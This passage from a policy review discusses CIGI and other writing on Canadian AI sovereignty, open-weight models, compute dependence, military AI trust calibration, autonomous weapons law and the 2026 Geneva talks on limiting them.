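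Araya and Ruiz-Soler's best argument is about what they call regulatory arbitrage. If rules differ, companies can move to the most lenient country, and governments may weaken their rules to attract them. Mutual recognition could make this worse, since a company might seek its assessment from the most lenient assessor and then use the result everywhere. Stevenson and da Mota partly answer this by demanding that countries verify one another's regimes. But verification needs inspectors and shared standards, so it starts to resemble the institutions Araya and Ruiz-Soler want.

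Araya and Ruiz-Soler concede that states may refuse to give up authority, that their priorities differ, that enforcement across borders is hard, and that rules go out of date quickly. They also doubt Canada's ability to lead, because its productive capacity is shrinking and it is losing talented people to other countries. They answer these problems mostly by calling for negotiation and new institutions. Their one concrete model is the network of AI safety institutes launched in Seoul, which they say has no regulatory power and does not include China.

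The framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed is narrower and easier to defend, because it leaves national governments to handle negligible risks. Da Mota can therefore support strict global limits on superintelligence and light coordination for ordinary commercial software without contradicting himself.

### Foreign policy, coalitions and open source

Canada will depend on foreign technology however it regulates AI. Branka Marijan, a senior fellow, thinks AI for All treats this dependence mainly as an economic problem, while the United States and China treat AI as a source of strategic power. Marijan wants an AI foreign policy that covers alliances, export controls, technical standards, access to computing power and military uses. It would also name the international forums where Canada intends to lead and require Canada to talk to rivals as well as friends.

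Marijan's favourite part of the strategy is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 to share AI models, infrastructure and research. The two governments are still working on it. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, held talks on AI sovereignty in Berlin, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026), a news release of 3 November. Marijan complains that the strategy mentions cooperation without explaining how it would work. Sovereignty can also conflict with cooperation, since allies that each build their own models and standards may find that their systems no longer work together.

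The charge that Ottawa overlooks geopolitics is a little harsh, since one of the six pillars is about alliances and 11 recent agreements with other countries cover AI. But the government mostly discusses these agreements in terms of investment and markets. Marijan also asks what "Canadian values" mean when money is at stake. That is a fair question, because the government says it wants an alliance of aligned democracies but a few pages later welcomes AI investment from the United Arab Emirates and cooperation with Saudi Arabia.

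An AI service depends on power, land, cooling, chips, networks, systems software, models and deployment. Mark Daley, who holds no CIGI fellowship, argues that each of these layers has its own weak points and so needs its own partners. The countries that can help Canada obtain chips may not be the ones it needs for testing models. This gives a practical meaning to "variable geometry", Carney's term for forming different coalitions on different issues.

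Daley worries that flexible coalitions can turn into a series of unprincipled deals. He would set some constraints in advance and apply them in every coalition: basic rule-of-law standards, honest procurement, open reasons for subsidies, security standards for critical infrastructure, and competition scrutiny of very large cloud companies. He also wants governments to design for public legitimacy from the start. The conditions are sensible, but Daley doesn't say who would hold a government to them when a partner that has scarce chips to offer asks for an exception.

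Elena Yunusov, another outside contributor, runs the Human Feedback Foundation, a Canadian AI non-profit. Yunusov argues in *Sovereignty Is Not Solitude* that a country gains independence by using and helping to build open-source AI, which anyone may run and change. The internet grew from open standards that the US government funded. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on an open database that scientists in many countries had built over decades and that no single country could have assembled. Yunusov wants public research money to go into open projects and reports a suggestion that the G7 countries pool resources to build open language models.

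Several of the people Yunusov quotes have a stake in open-source AI, including the head of the Mozilla Foundation and a policy chief at Meta, which has released downloadable models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the government has since accepted much of it. In AI for All, the government promises to lead an international effort to sustain open-source AI and to create a shared library of tools, but it gives no funding figure for either.

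### American access and Chinese downloads

Rafal Rohozinski, the senior fellow who runs SecDev, writes in its 2025 paper *Canada's Digital Crossroads* that between 64 and 70 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States and that over 80 percent of Canadian businesses rely on foreign-owned cloud providers. He considers full independence impossible. He argues that Canada should identify and build the few capabilities it cannot safely leave to others, and use its strengths in research and clean energy to bargain for the rest. He calls this "intelligent interdependence", a term from an industry cluster he co-chairs.

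The government's computing plans follow much the same logic, which it calls "build-partner-buy". It expects Canada's commercial users to need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. The sovereign projects it is negotiating would supply 850 megawatts, or about 15 percent, by then. Large foreign companies would provide much of the rest.

In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski warns that Washington could cut off rented models, and it has now done so. Just Security reports that the US government has used an export-control order to make Anthropic block foreign users from its Mythos model, which it considered too dangerous in the wrong hands.

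Chinese companies offer a way round this. Many of their best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the "weights"). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment from outside CIGI, describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which in August ranked third on one index of model performance and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. But Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download their models' weights. A country that builds its services on Chinese models could keep the copies it has but lose access to later models.

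### A downloaded model in a public agency

Suppose a federal agency downloads an open-weight model to help sort benefit applications and runs it on servers in Canada. Mark Surman, the head of the Mozilla Foundation, told Yunusov about four kinds of control that can be used to judge how independent the agency is.

Physical control depends on where the system runs, so the agency has it as long as the servers are in Canada. The agency would have the same physical control over a proprietary American model on those servers, so Surman thinks location alone proves little.

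The agency's legal control over a model depends on the licence. A developer can publish the weights and still restrict how people use them, so the agency has to check the terms before it builds a service on the model.

Administrative control covers updates and remote access. The agency gains most here, because the developer cannot withdraw or alter a copy that the agency holds. The agency could lose much of that advantage if it rents the servers from a foreign cloud company, because the company's staff might have remote access and its government might give it orders. Rohozinski cites the International Criminal Court, which lost Microsoft e-mail and other services after Washington objected to one of the court's decisions.

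Adaptive control is the freedom to change the system. The agency could train the model further on its own past cases and improve the model's French, which matters because the government has promised that its AI systems will work equally well in both official languages. But if the agency had only the weights, without the training data and code, it could not rebuild the model or find out exactly what it was trained on.

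Yunusov writes that open source satisfies all four tests. In this case, the download alone only partly meets the last two. The agency gets physical control through its choice of servers, and it gets legal control only if the licence is permissive.

Daley's layers bring out dependencies that Surman's test misses:

| Layer | The agency's position |
|---|---|
| Power, land and cooling | Canadian, though the grid has limited power to spare for large AI sites |
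| Chips | Foreign-made |
| Networks | Secure inside the agency, but traffic with the public may cross the United States |
| Systems software | Partly open, but chip makers supply some of it |
| Model | The agency keeps its copy, but later versions depend on a foreign developer |
| Deployment | The agency decides, under the Treasury Board directive |

Chips are the hardest of these to fix. AI for All acknowledges that companies make almost all AI processors outside Canada, and a large model needs many of them. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, far more than the memory of any single chip.

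Still, relying on US chips is less dangerous in the short run than renting a model. An agency's service can stop the same day if the US government blocks a rented model, but if it blocks chip exports, the agency can keep using the machines it has and look for another supplier before they wear out or demand outgrows them.

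## AI in war and the case for limits on autonomous weapons

Armed forces use AI both to advise people and to act without them. Decision-support systems search drone footage and other intelligence and recommend targets, which a person then approves or rejects. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United Nations talks deal with autonomous weapons, but CIGI's recent writers worry at least as much about decision support, because a person who approves each target in a few seconds may add very little judgment to the system's recommendation.

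Loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, usually attack only with a person's approval. But in a CIGI policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) cites reports that Ukraine's army uses some that finish an attack without that approval.

### Marijan on calibrated trust

In *Trust by Design?*, Marijan argues that a military should be able to justify its trust in an AI system. That requires clear claims about what the system can do, evidence for those claims, and people who are accountable for failures. Trust is calibrated when operators rely on the system about as far as the evidence supports. Otherwise, they trust it too much and approve recommendations they should have questioned, or trust it too little and ignore useful help.

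Suppose 90 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. An operator who accepts them all acts on ten errors, while one who rejects them all avoids those errors but loses the 90 correct recommendations. A third operator checks each one, catches eight errors and wrongly discards five good recommendations, leaving two errors and 85 correct results. To do that, the operator has to know when the system tends to fail, which its average accuracy does not show. Marijan warns that systems trained for one setting can fail unpredictably in another.

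The example leaves out how long each review takes. At 20 seconds each, an operator gets through 100 recommendations in about 33 minutes, but at ten minutes each the same work takes almost 17 hours. The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A wrongful strike kills people who should have lived, while a missed target may do no harm, or may lead to soldiers' deaths later. Anyone who considers a wrongful strike more than nine times as bad as a missed target would do better to reject all 100 recommendations than to accept them all. "Right" here means only that the system identified the target correctly. A strike on a real fighter is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

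Marijan's main example of overreliance comes from Gaza, where some Israeli operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that the target was a man. She says it is unclear how typical these accounts are because Israel has not disclosed its procedures. In *AI at War*, Marie Lamensch, an outside contributor who works at the Montreal Institute for Global Security, cites reports that a system called Lavender marked around 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, with an error rate of 10 percent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

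Marijan also cites a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which 54 percent were wary of trusting AI, but this is poor evidence of how soldiers treat a targeting system.

Rival states, by contrast, have too little trust in each other. If an autonomous drone makes a classification error and strays out of its zone, the other side may take it for the start of an attack and respond before anyone can explain. Cold War rivals reduced such risks by exchanging data, announcing exercises and admitting observers, and Marijan wants similar measures for AI. States would report each year on their military AI, including accidents and near misses, perhaps to a UN registry. They would also notify one another when an AI accident could have effects across a border. Regional groups could agree on narrower rules, such as keeping autonomous naval vehicles away from disputed borders.

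She recommends that each military conduct a "human agency impact assessment" for any AI that influences the use of force, like the one the Treasury Board directive requires for automated decisions. It could cover the operator's workload, how the system can fail and who has the authority to abort. A person would also have to actively approve any attack on a target that AI has identified.

The impact assessment looks like the most useful of these proposals, because it would make a military write down the workload and time pressure that an accuracy figure leaves out. The reporting scheme is less promising because it is voluntary. Marijan expects it to spread because countries that stay out will seem to have something to hide, but a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, held two months after her brief appeared, suggested that this pressure might not be enough. Kyle Volpi Hiebert, a visiting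 fellow at CIGI's Digital Policy Hub, reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of 85 countries signed the summit's agreement, and that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused.

### What human approval is worth

In her 2026 opinion piece *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan asks whether the human decision she wants to require still means much at the speed AI makes possible. She begins with the American war in Iran, where US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A strike on a girls' school killed at least 157 people, most of them students, and many suspected AI-assisted targeting. Marijan notes that later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence rather than AI itself.

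Lamensch puts the death toll at 175 and blames automation more than Marijan does. She agrees that the data were faulty or outdated, but adds that a rapid, automated process gave people little chance to notice. Marijan's account is more careful, because speed contributed to the deaths only if a slower review would have found the school, and neither writer shows that it would have.

The link to AI is firmer in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike for which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The acknowledgement shows that AI played a part, but not that human analysts working alone would have spared him.

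Marijan concludes that human judgment risks becoming "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". An officer may still sign off on every strike, but the system has already determined which options look credible and how long the officer has to consider them. She wants militaries to give operators the training, time and authority to challenge a recommendation, and to keep records that independent reviewers can use. Governments could do most of this without waiting for a treaty.

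Lamensch calls this danger automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, especially under pressure. She adds that AI may make war more frequent because it lowers the risk to a country's own forces. She also argues that AI can make uncertainty harder to understand, and CIGI published another piece in 2026 with a similar headline, *In the Age of AI, the Fog of War Thickens*. Lamensch concludes that governments have failed to set effective rules and that companies cannot set them instead, because a rival can always take a contract that one firm refuses.

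Hiebert describes how Anthropic refused to license its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or, until they were reliable enough, for fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and struck a replacement deal with OpenAI. Hours later, according to press reports Hiebert cites, American forces in Iran were still relying on Claude to help with intelligence assessments and strike planning. OpenAI's national security chief said its deal kept the models in the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons.

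Hiebert's larger point is that the great powers have lost interest in restraint. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promises to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI, and Chinese procurement records show the army developing systems to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. He thinks it is "magical thinking" to expect such states to give up a technology that serves them. He still wants middle powers to write a code of conduct and preserve it until the military powers see its value, though in the meantime it would do nothing about the weapons that worry him most.

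### Writers who want militaries to move faster

Other CIGI publications start from the danger of falling behind. In *Militarizing AI*, Kurtis Simpson and three co-authors, all outside contributors attached to Canada's Department of National Defence, warn that China is reorganising its armed forces around AI. They estimate that China spends close to US$2 billion a year on military AI, about as much as the United States. They call Canada's efforts embryonic, even though the department published its first AI strategy and opened an AI centre in 2024. They argue that Canada must bring its civilian AI strengths into defence and develop military AI with its NATO allies.

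Their evidence that China is ahead is weaker than it looks. They cite an Australian tracker that puts China first in 57 of 64 critical technologies, but the tracker measures influential research, not what an army can use in the field.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge moral and legal dilemmas "that we will need to confront" and list ethical and trustworthy use among the aims of Canada's strategy. They do not argue against limits, but they propose no rules of their own. Daniel Araya and Meg King took a similar position in a CIGI paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security* (2022). They wrote that AI could prove critical to Canada's forces and that militaries should analyse the risk of attacks on an AI system before deploying it. They also thought Canada could help rival militaries understand one another's capabilities and intentions, which is close to what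 Marijan later proposed.

So the disagreement is about how to weigh the benefits against the risks. It could still be sharp in practice, because a military rushing to catch up has a reason to cut the testing and review time that Marijan wants to protect.

Rapid automation is easier to justify in cyber defence than in weapons. CIGI's 2026 headline *AI Belongs on the Defence Side of the Cyber Ledger* is optimistic about AI's role there. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*, issued with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, also recommends AI for detecting threats and responding to them faster, provided that defenders use it safely and responsibly. If 100 security alerts include ten false ones, a defender who acts on all of them may disconnect ten healthy computers. The defender can usually reconnect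 them, although the interruption could do more harm in a hospital. Someone can therefore consistently favour rapid automation in cyber defence and strict limits on autonomous weapons.

### Martin's case for a treaty

In *Time for Canada to Take a Stand on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the legal scholar Craig Martin argues that Canada should support binding limits. CIGI lists the paper among its reviewed publications. Martin has no CIGI title in that list or in his own summary, *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), so he appears to be an outside contributor.

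International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. Martin draws on the view, held by the Red Cross and a growing number of legal scholars, that weapons with little or no human supervision cannot meet these requirements in all circumstances. The second requirement, proportionality, is perhaps the hardest to meet, since someone has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage in a situation that may have changed since launch. On this view, states need binding rules specific to autonomous weapons. A weapon that fails to meet the requirements in a crowded city might still meet them when used against missiles over open sea, so the argument supports a mixture of bans and restrictions, which Martin asks for, better than it supports a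 total ban.

Countries discuss limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries and separate protocols on particular weapons. Since 2024 the Dutch chair of its expert group has led work on a "rolling text", a draft of what an agreement might contain. Martin urges Canada to back negotiations based on this text.

He uses the argument about compliance to answer those who say existing law is enough. He tells those who think Canada should stay neutral that its ambiguity used to be understandable, but that the draft now closely matches what Canada says it wants, including meaningful human control. Canada could also build on the papers it has contributed on algorithmic bias and on how to regulate these weapons. He sees the speed of the technology as a reason to hurry, because militaries have arguably already used weapons with very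 little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran.

The remaining objection is that the convention works by consensus and never makes progress. Martin was right that support for the draft was growing. By September, 76 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text, and 70 of them were parties to the convention, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But under a consensus rule, one state can block an agreement. The proposed treaty on advanced AI would face a similar problem if powerful states refused to join.

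### The Geneva outcome and Canada's position

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short.

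*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of the legal advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text was drafted. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night its supporters were retreating, first to an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, then to a text that left its legal force open. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both had been cut. Løvold concludes that states serious about limits will have to look outside the convention. The talks survived, a slightly better outcome than Hiebert had feared, but any single country can still block the result in 2028.

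Canada was not among the seven countries that formally proposed negotiations before the conference. Other countries were free to support the plan, but since the final text needed consensus, one can infer only that Canada did not block it.

Canada's official statements on autonomous weapons are inconsistent. Its 2017 defence policy promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force, a phrase that Project Ploughshares, where Marijan works, criticized as too vague in *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban on autonomous weapons*. The government first took a position on a ban in a ministerial mandate letter of December 2019, according to a paper from the Balsillie School. Ploughshares later complained in *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* that the government never carried out that mandate. Canada instead joined the United States, Britain and three other countries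 in proposing principles that appeared to be voluntary.

Canada has remained active since then. It spoke at least five times at the March 2026 session of the expert group, by Automated Decision Research's count. Its defence department and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also invited delegates to a briefing on responsible military AI procurement, according to a notice from SIPRI (2026). But in July Martin found that Canada supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons in words while avoiding concrete support for a binding treaty. Under the Geneva agreement, Canada can maintain that position until 2028, unless other countries start treaty talks elsewhere and ask it to join.
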